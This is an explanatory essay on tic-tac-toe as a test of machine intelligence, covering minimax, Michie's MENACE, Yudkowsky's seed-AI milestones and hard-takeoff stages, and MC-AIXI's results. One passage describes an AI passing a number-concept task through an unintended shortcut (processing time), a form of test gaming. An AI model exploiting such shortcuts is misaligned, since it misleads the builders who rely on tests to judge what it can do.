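# Toy games as benchmarks of general intelligence and their limits

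## Tic-tac-toe and the different ways a machine can play it

Tic-tac-toe, called noughts and crosses in Britain, is a pencil-and-paper game played on a three-by-three grid. Two players take turns marking squares, one with X and the other with O, and the first to fill a row, column or diagonal wins. If the grid fills up without such a line, the game is a draw. Machines have played tic-tac-toe since 1950, and artificial intelligence researchers have used it ever since as an exercise, an illustration and sometimes a test. It is the standard example of a toy game, meaning one that has few positions and fixed, fully stated rules, serves as a test, and is of little interest in itself.

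Does perfect play at tic-tac-toe show anything about a machine's general intelligence? General intelligence is the ability to do well, or learn to do well, at a wide range of tasks, including ones nobody prepared the system for. A related hope is self-improvement, where a system changes its own program to become more capable, including at making further changes. Although tic-tac-toe looks remote from both, Michie (1963) argued in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* that games "provide a microcosm of intellectual activity in general", because even simple ones call on learning from experience, inductive reasoning and the testing of hypotheses. That may well be true of people, but tic-tac-toe is so small that a machine can arrive at the same moves in many other ways.

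### The size of the game and why it ends in a draw

Each square is empty, X or O, so the grid has 3^9, or 19,683, possible arrangements. Most of these, such as five Xs and no Os, never occur in play. Players can reach only 5,478 positions, or 765 if rotations and reflections of the same pattern count once. There are more games than positions because different orders of play can lead to the same grid. The nine squares can be filled in 362,880 orders, but many games end before the grid is full. Excluding moves made after a game has ended, *Generalised agent for solving higher board states of tic tac toe* (2022) counts 255,168 valid games. A modern computer can go through all of them in moments.

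Tic-tac-toe always ends in a draw when neither player makes a mistake. Half of the proof, that the second player cannot force a win, needs no calculation. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could put a mark anywhere, then pretend to be the second player and follow that strategy. The extra mark never hurts, and if the strategy calls for a square the first player already holds, the first player can mark any free square instead. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible. *God numbers for Graphs, Games and Groups* (2026) recounts how the mathematicians Alfred Hales and Robert Jewett used this strategy-stealing argument for a whole family of such games.

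The other half requires checking cases. Symmetry leaves the first player only three different openings: a corner, the centre or the middle of an edge. The second player has a safe reply to each. Against a corner, the only safe reply is the centre. If O takes the opposite corner instead, X takes a third corner, which threatens a line along the side, and O has to block it. X then takes the last corner, threatening two lines at once, and O can block only one.

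### Minimax

The general method for finding the best move is minimax, which chooses the move whose worst outcome, over all replies by the opponent, is best. A finished game scores 1 if X has won, −1 if O has won and 0 for a draw. *Looking ahead*, a column by Casselman for the American Mathematical Society, explains how to work backwards from these scores. A position takes the highest value among the positions one move away when it is X's turn, and the lowest when it is O's.

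Here is a position after six moves, with X to play. The empty squares carry the numbers 3, 4 and 6.

```
 X | O | 3
---+---+---
 4 | O | 6
---+---+---
 O | X | X
```

O would complete a diagonal by taking square 3. X has three possible moves, O has two replies to each, and after that the game is over or has one square left.

| X's move | O's two replies and what follows | Worst score for X |
|---|---|---|
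| 3 | O at 4: X completes the right-hand column at 6 (1). O at 6: X fills 4, no line (0) | 0 |
| 4 | O at 3: O has the diagonal (−1). O at 6: X fills 3, no line (0) | −1 |
| 6 | O at 3: O has the diagonal (−1). O at 4: X completes the right-hand column at 3 (1) | −1 |

Square 6 scores −1 because minimax assumes the opponent makes the best reply. The move sets up a win in the right-hand column and would work against an opponent who overlooked their own diagonal. Square 3 scores 0, the highest of the three, so the position is a draw with correct play. The same calculation, carried back through every earlier position, gives the empty grid a value of 0 too.

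Zermelo's theorem, which Ernst Zermelo announced in 1912 and the Hungarian mathematicians Dénes König and László Kalmár later repaired, shows that in two-player games of this sort, including chess, either one player can force a win or each can force at least a draw. It doesn't identify which of these is true for a given game. A game is solved when the result under perfect play is known from every position. Tic-tac-toe is solved in this sense, but *God numbers for Graphs, Games and Groups* notes that the related game on a five-by-five-by-five cube is not.

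### Three machines that play alike

Machines played perfect tic-tac-toe before the term "artificial intelligence" existed. In 1950, visitors to the Canadian National Exhibition in Toronto could play against Bertie the Brain, a four-metre-tall computer that the engineer Josef Kates had built to advertise a new vacuum tube. They pressed one of nine buttons, and the machine lit up its reply. Kates designed the top setting to be unbeatable, but he could lower the difficulty for children. Two years later Sandy Douglas, a doctoral student at Cambridge, wrote the program now known as OXO for the university's EDSAC computer. Users chose a square with a telephone dial, and the program played perfectly, showing its moves on a small screen.

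The simplest way to make a machine play this well is to give it a stored table. Somebody works out a safe move for every position in advance, and the machine looks up the current position and plays the stored move. The game is unfinished in 4,520 of the 5,478 positions, so the table needs at most 4,520 entries, and far fewer if symmetrical positions share an entry. Rules of thumb shrink it further. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's program of 1972 used a ranked list: win if you can, otherwise block, otherwise create two threats at once, and so on down to taking an empty edge. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a neural network that combines tiers of such rules with 80 table entries, 1.8 per cent of the 4,520. An exhaustive search of the game tree confirmed that the network never loses, whether it moves first or second.

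A minimax program stores the rules, a way of scoring finished games and the procedure above, but no moves. It runs the procedure again on every turn. It can also skip replies that wouldn't change the result. In the position above, once it has found that O wins by answering 4 with 3, it doesn't need to examine O's other reply, because no score is lower than −1. In tic-tac-toe the program can search to the end of the game, so it doesn't need to estimate who is ahead. In chess the end is usually too far off to reach, so programs stop at some depth and estimate.

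The difference between search and table matters when the rules change. If completing a line now loses, the search program can play the new game perfectly as soon as the sign in its scoring is changed, while the table is useless until someone works it out again.

A learning machine starts without the right moves or a way to calculate them. Michie described one in 1961, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine (MENACE). According to Brooks's *Machine Learning Explained*, Michie was then a lecturer in surgical science at Edinburgh and had little hope of getting time on a computer, so he built the machine out of matchboxes.

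MENACE always moved first. Each matchbox stood for one position the machine could face on its first four turns, and rotations and reflections of a position shared a box. The fifth turn needed no boxes because only one square was left. Michie counted 287 boxes. Brooks and other people who have rebuilt the machine count 304: one for the first turn, 12 for the second, 108 for the third and 183 for the fourth. Each box held coloured beads, with one colour for each available square. The operator found the box that matched the grid, then shook and tilted it. The colour of the bead that rolled into the point of a V-shaped partition gave the move.

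MENACE learned after each game. If it had lost, the operator removed the bead it had played from each box used. After a draw, the operator added one extra bead of the colour played to each of those boxes, and after a win, three. The boxes for the first turn started with four beads of each colour, those for the second with three, then two, then one, so each result changed the odds of late moves most. A losing choice on the fourth turn was eliminated at once, while the chance of repeating a losing opening fell only from 33 per cent to 27 in Brooks's reconstruction, where each opening starts with four beads out of 12. This is reasonable because the last mistake is the most likely cause of a defeat.

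MENACE improved quickly, according to published accounts. Its first tournament, against Michie himself, lasted 220 games over two days. Scroggs (2015), in *MENACE*, puts the playing time at 16 hours. *How to build a game-learning machine* (Gardner, 1962) reports that the machine was drawing consistently after the twentieth game. Michie then tried unsound variations to catch it out. These worked until the machine adjusted to them, and Michie withdrew after losing eight games out of ten.

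That record probably overstates how well MENACE played. It won much less often in Brooks's simulations, and Brooks suspects that Michie chose the training games carefully. The results also depended heavily on the opponent. When trained against a perfect player, MENACE learned to draw every game, usually within about 200 games. That version then lost 14 per cent of its games against an opponent who moved at random, because random moves led to positions it had rarely or never encountered. A version trained against a player who erred on a quarter of its moves drew 99 per cent of its games against the perfect player and lost only 2 per cent to the random one. The version trained against the random player did worst against the perfect player, still losing 72 per cent of its games after 4,000 training games, compared with 76 per cent with no training.

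Michie also simulated the machine on a computer with both sides learning at once, an early form of the self-play that later programs used for Go and chess. Both sides played at close to expert level after a few hundred games.

Even a fully trained MENACE contains nothing that corresponds to "three in a row". Each box is separate, so training one to complete a diagonal has no effect on the box for a position where a column could be completed. Brooks compares this with a child, who learns in the first minute to complete a line if possible and otherwise to block the opponent's. Without any training, a program that follows those two rules and otherwise moves at random will draw 82 per cent of its games against a perfect player.

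### What an observer can tell from the moves

If a lookup table, a search program and a well-trained MENACE each play a perfect opponent, all three draw. An observer who sees only the moves cannot tell which one calculated, which one looked up the answer and which one had beads taken away until it stopped losing. The score does not even establish perfect play, since one version of MENACE drew every game with a perfect player and then lost to a random one. A cruder example comes from American arcades of the 1970s, where customers played tic-tac-toe against a chicken. A computer chose the moves, and a light hidden from the customer showed the bird where to go.

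To find out more, the observer has to change the game, follow the machine while it learns, or look inside it, which has its own complications. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network chess program in which earlier researchers had found signs of learned look-ahead. On some puzzles the correct move, sometimes an immediate checkmate, appeared in the network's middle layers, and then later layers replaced it with a safer one. The look-ahead was working normally on those puzzles, and when the researchers pushed the network away from its preference for safety, it solved 71.7 per cent of them. The quality of a move is therefore weak evidence of whether a machine looks ahead.

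Tic-tac-toe also has a low ceiling, meaning that systems of different ability can all reach the top score. The best possible result against a perfect opponent is a draw, which OXO could achieve in 1952 and no later machine can improve on.

A machine can do better than draw against weaker opponents. Minimax gives all three openings the same value, 0, but a corner opening leaves the second player only one safe reply out of eight, while the centre or an edge leaves four. Against people who make mistakes, a machine that opens in the corner therefore has more chances to win than an equally unbeatable one that opens on an edge. How much more it wins depends on the opponent. There is a maximum win rate against any opponent with fixed habits, and tic-tac-toe has so few positions that a program with a record of those habits can calculate it.

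## Tic-tac-toe in Yudkowsky's 2001 milestones for self-improving AI

On 5 August 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky sent SL4, a futurist mailing list, a list of engineering goals as first steps towards an AI that could improve itself. He was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). His message included a guess about when such an AI could learn tic-tac-toe. The AI he had in mind would play by thinking about the board, with parts that it could also use to think about other things and, much later, about its own program. Perfect play alone would have been no achievement, because computers had managed it for almost fifty years.

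### Seed AI and the choreographed thought

In *Milestones for GISAI*, Yudkowsky (2001) called the intended system a seed AI. GISAI stands for "General Intelligence and Seed AI", the title of a longer design document. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) defines a seed AI as one designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself, with each improvement helping it make the next. LessWrong, a site Yudkowsky later founded, credits him with the term.

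Yudkowsky expected self-improvement to help only once an AI had some intelligence to apply, and he thought human programmers would make nearly all of the early progress. They would first have to build a weak general mind, so most of the milestones concern ordinary thinking.

The parts of the system work in isolation at the first milestone and together at the second, where they produce a single "choreographed" thought. The designers decide in advance what the thought will be, which symbols it will contain and how these fit together, then run the system and fix whatever goes wrong until it produces that thought. The machinery must still be general, and Yudkowsky ruled out "rigged demo" points, where someone has written special code for the case being shown. If the chosen thought were "there are three billiard balls", for instance, the programmers could adjust the parts that perceive objects,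 retrieve memories and combine symbols, but they could not add an instruction to output that sentence whenever three balls appeared.

In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky describes two faults of special-case code. Programmers learn to solve problems, so when they set a challenge for the mind they are building, they are tempted to write code that solves it directly. If one of them adds a routine that blocks whenever the opponent has two in a row, the AI will block correctly, but it may be unable to take the routine apart and adapt it. Yudkowsky calls this opacity. The AI will also lack the related ideas, such as threat and prevention, that it would have needed to work out blocking for itself. He calls this isolation. Both faults are worse in a seed AI than in an ordinary program because a seed AI is supposed to rework its own contents.

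### Symbols, thoughts and deliberation

After the first two milestones, the list divides into three tracks. Steps numbered 3 concern symbols, steps numbered 4 concern the structure of thoughts, and steps numbered 5 concern deliberation, meaning sequences of thoughts.

| Step | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 3a | Uses a few symbols that programmers wrote by hand, such as "three billiard balls" |
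| 3b | Extends them to cases such as three sets of four balls, to other senses and to counting |
| 3c | Uses a handwritten symbol for "number" |
| 3d1 | Forms "three billiard balls" in a choreographed way after programmers delete the symbol for "three" |
| 3d2 | Forms "three billiard balls" without choreography, in a model world where the symbol is obvious and useful |
| 3d3 | Forms "three billiard balls" and then "three", with choreography |
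| 3d4 | Forms both in a model world, without choreography |
| 3e | Forms "number" without choreography |
| 4a | Uses several fixed thought patterns with gaps that different symbols can fill |
| 4b | Has enough patterns to express very simple plans and descriptions, on the level of "See Spot run" |
| 4c | Builds thoughts from local rules, as freely as people build grammatical sentences |
| 5a | Produces one choreographed thought in response to a choreographed mental image |
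| 5b | Produces a choreographed sequence of thoughts |
| 5c | Produces real sequences of thoughts, though possibly from ready-made patterns |

The tracks correspond to concepts, thoughts and deliberation, the top three of the five levels in the 2002 paper. The lower two are code and sensory modalities. Yudkowsky had described much the same layers in April 2001 in a mailing-list reply, *Re: Contextualizing seed-AI proposals*. A sensory modality is a system for perceiving some environment, and it need not resemble a human sense. For a very early AI, Yudkowsky suggested a modality for simulated billiard balls, a 100-by-100 Go board or program code. A modality detects features and can also run in reverse to produce a mental image. Concepts are patterns learned from experience that can be used to recognise something in a mental image or to change the image. A thought combines concepts to alter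 the current image, and deliberation uses sequences of thoughts to explain, predict and plan.

The message calls these concepts "symbols". The 2002 paper mostly avoids the word because AI programs had often used symbols that were only labels. In such a program, an item named "hamburger" might have no connection with the sight or smell of a hamburger.

Yudkowsky uses "five" as an example of a concept with underlying content. To test whether a group has five members, the AI recalls a group of five and pairs its members one to one with those of the new group. If neither group has anything left over, the new group counts as five. A programmer could easily write a faster counter, but one written for billiard balls would not count groups of balls, or sounds, unless the programmer had thought of those too. The slower procedure applies to anything the AI can pair up, which is roughly the advance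 from 3a to 3b. The AI can also alter the procedure to test for "more than five" by requiring a leftover object in the new group, or for "as many as" by comparing two new groups directly.

The steps for thoughts require only 3a, and those for deliberation require only 4a, so work on each of these tracks can begin before the previous one is finished. Yudkowsky expected progress in roughly the reverse order, with 5c before 4c and 4c before 3c, and he thought 3e would be extremely difficult. He also said he had left out a great deal, including memory, the sensory modalities, and how to distinguish facts from suppositions and goals.

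### Where tic-tac-toe comes

Yudkowsky guessed that you could teach an AI tic-tac-toe at "5c+4a+3b (optimistic) or 5c+4b+3d2". Both versions require 5c, so the AI must have real trains of thought rather than a sequence that its designers scripted. In the optimistic version, the AI needs only a few patterns, which can have gaps, and symbols that programmers supply. In the other, it needs enough patterns to express a simple plan and the ability to form an elementary concept on its own when its surroundings make that concept useful. The two guesses differ mainly over whether an AI could learn the game with concepts it was given or would have to be capable of forming its own. Neither requires the free thought of 4c or the ability to discover "number".

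The message also describes what an AI could do at nearby stages. At 5c+4b+3b, thoughts could take over many jobs from small pieces of code in Flare, the programming language planned for the project. At 5c+4b+3c, the thoughts would "start to be a little intelligent and a little adaptive". Serious intelligence and occasional creativity would come at 5c+4c+3c. Both guesses make tic-tac-toe a very early milestone. The optimistic guess puts it below all of these stages, and the other puts it slightly above the point where thoughts become a little intelligent, if the symbol steps come in the order listed.

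### One blocking move

Yudkowsky does not explain in the message how the AI would choose a move. The following illustration is put together from the milestones and the 2002 paper. It uses the position from the minimax discussion, with the AI playing X.

```
 X | O | 3
---+---+---
 4 | O | 6
---+---+---
 O | X | X
```

1. The sensory modality presents the grid as squares, marks and lines.
2. The AI pairs the Os on the rising diagonal with a remembered group of three. One member of the remembered group has no partner, and the diagonal has one empty square. Together these match a concept that might be called "one short of a line". The middle column also contains two Os, but an X fills its third square, so the concept does not apply.
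3. The match triggers a thought pattern with three gaps, "this player can complete this line at this square". The AI fills the gaps with O, the diagonal and square 3.
4. The thought changes the mental image. The AI now pictures an O on square 3 and a lost game, and it keeps this apart from its image of the actual board.
5. The imagined loss conflicts with the AI's goal, so it looks for a belief about how to prevent it. It finds that nobody can mark a square twice, which makes filling square 3 a new, smaller goal.
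6. The AI can reach that goal with a single action, and it puts an X on square 3.

A minimax program also chooses square 3, after scoring the possible continuations, and a stored table contains the move. The AI in the example would probably need far more computation than either, since Yudkowsky expected matching images against a large stock of concepts to be one of the most computationally demanding processes in AI. It may well play worse than both, because nothing in these six steps looks two moves ahead. But "one short of a line" would also apply to a larger grid, and an AI that can think "this player can complete this line at this square" could adapt that pattern to other threats. For the less optimistic version of the guess, the programmers might delete "one short of a line" and let the AI play until it formed the concept again.

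### From the game to a hard takeoff

Yudkowsky divided development into three stages, and tic-tac-toe belongs to the first. In stage I, the builders try to achieve general intelligence, and the AI modifies itself only unintelligently, through rules of thumb that adjust other rules of thumb, as in Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko. In stage II, the AI uses its general intelligence to modify itself. It comes to understand its own design and rewrites itself from the programming language Flare into machine code, the instructions a processor runs directly. In stage III, the work is more like teaching than programming. The AI's skills, especially in design, rise to human level, or it acquires more computing power, until it reaches the Singularity, when AI passes human intelligence. Stages I and II would overlap, and stage III would probably be shorter than either.

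The message defines a hard takeoff separately from these stages. A hard takeoff has begun when an AI is improving itself, needs no significant further human input, and will not stop until it is well beyond human intelligence. An AI that has only started to change its own code doesn't qualify. In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky compared the process to a row of dominoes, because it continues only if each improvement makes the next one possible. He wrote that nobody knew at what point self-improvement would become open-ended.

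Yudkowsky expected a hard takeoff to come after the AI had a humanlike kind of intelligence but well before it equalled people. For safety, however, he thought developers should assume it could begin in stage II or even stage I. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), published that June, had described a design for a benevolent, or "Friendly", AI. In the milestones message, he required the structure of that design to be complete before the AI moved to machine code or showed significant creativity in modelling itself. He therefore wanted developers to be careful even with an AI as primitive as a tic-tac-toe player.

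### Why the machinery would matter

In Yudkowsky's scheme, the stage defines the milestone and the game only illustrates it. Because the scheme ranks programs by their machinery rather than their score, an AI that thinks its way through tic-tac-toe and sometimes loses may have reached 5c+4a+3b, while a perfect program that someone writes in an afternoon has not.

This makes more sense if general intelligence begins in a weak form. In Yudkowsky's account, evolution produced very complex animals without general intelligence before it produced humans. He expected AI to begin instead with a primitive general intelligence and become more complex. The right parts, even in simplified form, might work together as a "complete but imbecilic mind", which its builders could then develop. Such a mind would do badly at most things, so developers who compared it with a specialised program by performance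 would keep choosing the specialised program.

Learning doesn't make a system general either. Yudkowsky distinguishes generality from genericity, which means that a method can be trained on many different problems. His examples of generic methods are neural networks and evolutionary algorithms, which work on any problem where small changes can lead towards a solution steadily enough for the available computing power. But he argues that a learning algorithm is not a complete mind. Michie's matchbox machine is generic in this sense. Someone could relabel the boxes for another small game and the beads would work just as well, but the machine couldn't think about either game.

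Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to chess in the 2002 paper. People have no built-in sense for chess positions, so they have to deliberate about them. Engineers can build a system that handles the positions more directly, but its method will be very different from a person's and won't generalise beyond chess. "Hence Deep Blue," he writes, meaning the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He doesn't object to search itself. Elsewhere in the paper he imagines Kasparov connecting his brain to a computer and writing search trees that feed into his intuitive view of the board, which would make search a tool within a mind that could also do other things.

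He also sorts AI systems into grades of intelligence. Tool-level AI follows behaviour that programmers specified directly, or learns in a single domain with a ready-made algorithm. He considered it "highly overrated" as a step towards anything more. Prehuman AI falls far short of human intelligence but has at least some mindlike behaviour and several parts working together. In his example, a general kitchen robot might be a prehuman chef, but a toaster oven is not. By these definitions OXO, the 1952 Cambridge program, is tool-level AI, while the tic-tac-toe player in the milestones would be prehuman AI, even if both drew every game.

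Playing tic-tac-toe is a check on the builders' account of the AI's machinery. One might object that the game is unnecessary if they can tell that the machinery is right by examining it, and uninformative if they can't. The 2002 paper suggests an answer, though not in reply to this objection. Builders can easily deceive themselves about what they have built. They may name a piece of data "threat" and believe that the program understands threats, when the connection exists only in their own minds. Yudkowsky argues that tests of usefulness are harder to cheat. If "threat" really functions as a concept, the AI should be able to use it to choose a blocking move. Interpreting the result still requires the builders' account, so each is weak evidence alone, but they are considerably stronger together.

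### Weaknesses of the proposal

The main weakness is that tic-tac-toe is a poor check of this kind, because it doesn't meet the 2002 paper's own standards for small training problems, which the paper calls microtasks. A microtask might present the AI with a series of gates, each of which opens for one of several actions, and the AI has to work out the rule. It succeeds when it passes ten gates in a row at the first attempt. With two choices at each gate, the odds of doing that by luck are one in 1,024. The designers must also supply enough variations that the AI can't solve the problem from memory. Tic-tac-toe has so few positions that an AI could memorize what to do in each one, which wouldn't be possible in a larger domain. Yudkowsky calculates that a table of answers for adding two 32-bit numbers, a size computers then handled routinely, would need about 18 billion billion entries.

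Tic-tac-toe also demands little of a player's model of the world. Yudkowsky lists four increasingly strict tests of how well a mind's model fits the world: the model corresponds to something, it predicts, it lets the mind choose among given actions, and it lets the mind invent new ones. Choosing among given actions is easiest when there are few enough to consider each in turn. A tic-tac-toe player never has more than nine moves to choose from and never has to invent one.

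Even a well-designed task can have unintended solutions. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that is supposed to learn "five". If it takes about the same time to perceive each object, it could pass by picking out the groups that take about 20 milliseconds to process, without any concept of number. Psychologists had run into a similar problem with infants who appeared to notice how many objects they were shown. A later experiment found that infants were responding to the total length of the objects' outlines.

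For these reasons, an outsider could not tell which stage an AI had reached from a record of its games, and the builders would have trouble too. Step 3d2, which comes closest to a proper experiment, involves deleting a concept, putting the AI in a suitable world and seeing whether the concept returns. Someone still has to judge whether the world made the answer too obvious. The difference between choreographed and real thought is even harder to check, because it depends on what the designers arranged beforehand. To check it, outsiders would need access to the system and a reliable history of how it was built.

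Yudkowsky proposed one kind of evidence that doesn't depend on the builders' claims, but it is only available later. He wrote that getting an AI to put virtual pegs into virtual holes is not impressive in itself, but will "have been" impressive if what the AI learns carries over and it goes on to solve harder problems. The same would apply to tic-tac-toe, so nobody could be sure at the time that the AI's first sensible game mattered.

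The placement of the game is also only a guess. The message gives no argument for it, and the two versions are several steps apart on the symbol track. The theory behind the steps was untested too. Yudkowsky called his 2002 account descriptive rather than constructive, meaning that it described what the parts of a mind do but not how to build them. He could not promise that it would work, and he planned to test it by building a mind as soon as his institute had the money. According to LessWrong's entry on seed AI, written when the institute still had its old name, no seed AI was known to exist.

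The steps belong to one design, so they are hard to apply to any other. Step 4b does not apply to a program that learns tic-tac-toe without separate concepts and thought patterns, so such a program has not failed it. Its makers would need a different test to find out whether it forms ideas that it can use elsewhere.

Yudkowsky himself raised the most important doubt at the end of the message. He believed he knew how to do many things that should be sufficient for a hard takeoff, but he didn't know whether they were necessary. AIs have advantages that people lack, so an AI might take off without a particular ability even if human intelligence depends on it. The 2002 paper goes further and allows that general cognition might not be required, since evolution produced intelligence without having general cognition itself. If an AI could not think its way through a game of tic-tac-toe, it would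 have missed a milestone on Yudkowsky's route, but he would not have taken that as proof that it was far from improving itself.

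## One program that learns many small games

A machine that has only stored the right moves for tic-tac-toe is useless at poker. Under Yudkowsky's milestones, testers would detect such a machine by looking inside it, but they could also test it on several different games. If one program does well at all of them without being rewritten in between, it must be relying on something more general than a table of moves. On this view, the evidence for general intelligence comes much more from the variety of games than from any single game.

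In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, reported that one program had learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man, Kuhn poker (which uses only three cards) and other games by trial and error, without being given the rules. He wrote that such results "give new hope that the grand goal of Artificial General Intelligence is not elusive". He was judging his own research, since he had devised the theory behind the program and co-written the paper that tested it.

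### AIXI

The theory describes an ideal agent called AIXI. In each cycle, the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward from its environment. In tic-tac-toe the action is a choice of square, the observation is the board after the opponent's reply, and the reward depends on the result. The agent chooses actions to collect as much reward as possible, but it starts without information about what produces the reward.

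AIXI deals with this ignorance by considering every computer program that might be generating its environment. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight and simple explanations count for most. When a program's output conflicts with what AIXI has observed, AIXI discards it. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over the programs that remain. In Hutter's notation, the action in cycle k is:

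```
a_k = argmax_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m}
      [r_k + … + r_m] · Σ_{q : U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_mr_m} 2^(−ℓ(q))
```

The letters a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, and m is the last cycle of the agent's life. U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and q is a program for it. The last sum adds the weights of all the programs that reproduce the history so far and lead to one particular future. The square bracket is the total reward in that future. The rest of the formula works backwards from the possible futures, much as minimax does. It takes the maximum wherever the agent acts and an average wherever the environment responds, whereas minimax assumes the worst response.

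The position from the minimax discussion shows how AIXI differs from minimax. X could take square 3, 4 or 6, and minimax scored these 0, −1 and −1. Suppose AIXI is playing X, has learned that its opponent moves at random, and receives 2 for a win, 1 for a draw and −2 for a loss. Square 3 leads to a win or a draw with equal probability, so its expected reward is 1.5. Square 4 leads to a loss or a draw (−0.5), and square 6 to a loss or a win (0). AIXI also chooses square 3, but it prefers 6 to 4, while minimax treats those two squares as equally bad.

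Hutter calls AIXI a mathematical "solution" (his quotation marks) of the AI problem and describes it as more a theory or definition than an algorithm. No computer can run it because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, including some that never finish, and no general procedure can identify all of those.

### A version that a computer can run

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) describes MC-AIXI, a program that runs on an ordinary workstation. Like AIXI, it predicts what the environment will do and uses those predictions to plan, but it does both with less computation.

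Veness and colleagues replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller set of models for prediction, called prediction suffix trees. The program stores its history as a string of bits, and a suffix tree predicts the next bit from the most recent ones. In one of their examples, the chance that the next bit is 1 is 0.1 if the last bit was 1, 0.3 if the string ended in 10, and 0.5 if it ended in 00. The program learns these probabilities by counting the bits that occur in each context. After *a* zeros and *b* ones, it estimates the chance that the next bit is 1 as (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1). For example, after three ones and one zero, the estimate is 3.5/5, or 0.7.

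Nobody knows beforehand how far back a tree should look, so the program uses a method called context tree weighting to average over every tree up to a fixed depth. Each tree has a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of a code that describes its shape. This favours small trees, just as AIXI favours short programs. If the maximum depth is three, the example tree has a five-bit code and a weight of 1/32, while a tree that ignores the past has a one-bit code and a weight of 1/2. The number of possible trees is enormous, but they share branches, so the algorithm can compute the exact average in time proportional to the depth. At each node, it averages the probability from that node's own counts with the product of the results from the two branches below, giving each equal weight.

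The agent's actions are part of the context, but the program doesn't predict them. It uses a separate set of trees for each bit of the observation and reward. In tic-tac-toe, the board takes 18 bits, two for each square, and the reward takes three, so there are 21 sets.

For planning, the program uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that had recently been very successful in computer Go. It samples possible futures instead of examining them all:

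1. The program begins with the current situation and tries an action in imagination. If it has tried all the available actions before, it favours those with a high average reward so far, with a bonus for those it has tried less often.
2. It draws an observation and a reward at random from its own predictions.
3. When it reaches a situation that is not yet in the search tree, it adds the situation and continues with random actions as far as a fixed horizon.
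4. It adds up the rewards and updates the average for every situation and action along the way.

After hundreds or thousands of these simulations, the program takes the action with the highest average reward. It also needs a separate rule for exploration because it looks only a few cycles ahead. AIXI tries an unfamiliar action whenever the information is likely to increase its lifetime reward, but MC-AIXI would miss most of these benefits. Veness and colleagues therefore made it act at random some of the time, and less often as it learned.

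### The nine test problems

Veness and colleagues tested the program on nine problems, four of them recognisable games. In the table, experience means the number of cycles the program needed to come close to the best possible score. The last column gives its average reward per cycle after that.

| Problem | Task | Context (bits) | Horizon (cycles) | Experience (cycles) | Simulations per action | Average reward |
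|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D maze | Reach one of four cells with no useful observations | 32 | 10 | 5,000 | 250 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | Find the cheese, seeing only adjacent walls | 96 | 8 | 2,500 | 500 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | Listen for a tiger, then open the other door | 96 | 5 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | The same, but sit to listen and stand to open | 96 | 4 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 |
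| 4×4 grid | Reach a corner with no useful observations | 96 | 12 | 25,000 | 500 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | Play an opponent who moves at random | 64 | 9 | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.60 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Exploit an opponent who repeats rock after winning with it | 32 | 4 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | Play an opponent with an equilibrium strategy | 42 | 2 | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 |
| Pac-Man | Eat pills and avoid ghosts with a limited view | 96 | 4 | Best score unknown | 500 to 5,000 | n/a |

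The program came close to the best possible score on all eight smaller problems. In Kuhn poker, for example, the second player can average at most 1/18 per round, or about 0.06, against such an opponent. The program also matched or beat two earlier learning programs, U-Tree and Active-LZ, wherever a comparison was possible. Active-LZ was too slow to run on tic-tac-toe because it has to go through all 19,683 possible observations on every cycle.

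Pac-Man is much larger, with about 10^60 states. The program learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors. But its score kept rising with more experience and more simulations.

The same program learned all of these, but Veness and colleagues chose the context length, horizon and exploration rate separately for each problem, and the program started learning from scratch each time. A horizon of two cycles suits Kuhn poker, where a round ends almost at once, but would be far too short for the grid. These settings give the program far less information than a game's rules would, but they reflect what the researchers knew about each problem.

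The problems also required little planning. Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search with a simpler planner that tries each immediate action, continues with random moves and compares the average results. The score in tic-tac-toe fell only from 0.60 to 0.59, and the scores in Kuhn poker, the grid and the 1D maze stayed the same. The tree search made a large difference only in extended tiger, where it scored 3.97 against the simpler planner's −0.97. They attributed the small differences elsewhere to their modest choice of problems, where an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead. The results are therefore better evidence that the program could learn to predict small environments than that it could plan ahead in them.

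### How well it learned tic-tac-toe

The program received a reward of 2 for a win, 1 for a draw, −2 for a loss and −3 for trying to mark an occupied square. Other moves earned nothing. A win takes at least three moves, so no player can average more than 2/3 per move. To average 0.60, the program must have won at least about seven games in eight.

That is good play against an opponent who moves at random, but it doesn't show that the program plays perfectly. After training against a random opponent, MENACE still did badly against a perfect one. Veness and colleagues report no tic-tac-toe games against a stronger player. Their program may have learned to defend well, but it had little need to, since a random opponent often misses a winning move.

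MC-AIXI also needed a lot of experience. Half a million cycles is probably around 100,000 games, whereas Brooks's MENACE usually learned to draw with a perfect player within about 200. The comparison is rough because the opponents were different and MC-AIXI was still choosing more than half its moves at random at the end. MENACE also had much less to learn, because its boxes offered only legal moves and merged symmetrical positions, while MC-AIXI had to discover that it couldn't mark an occupied square.

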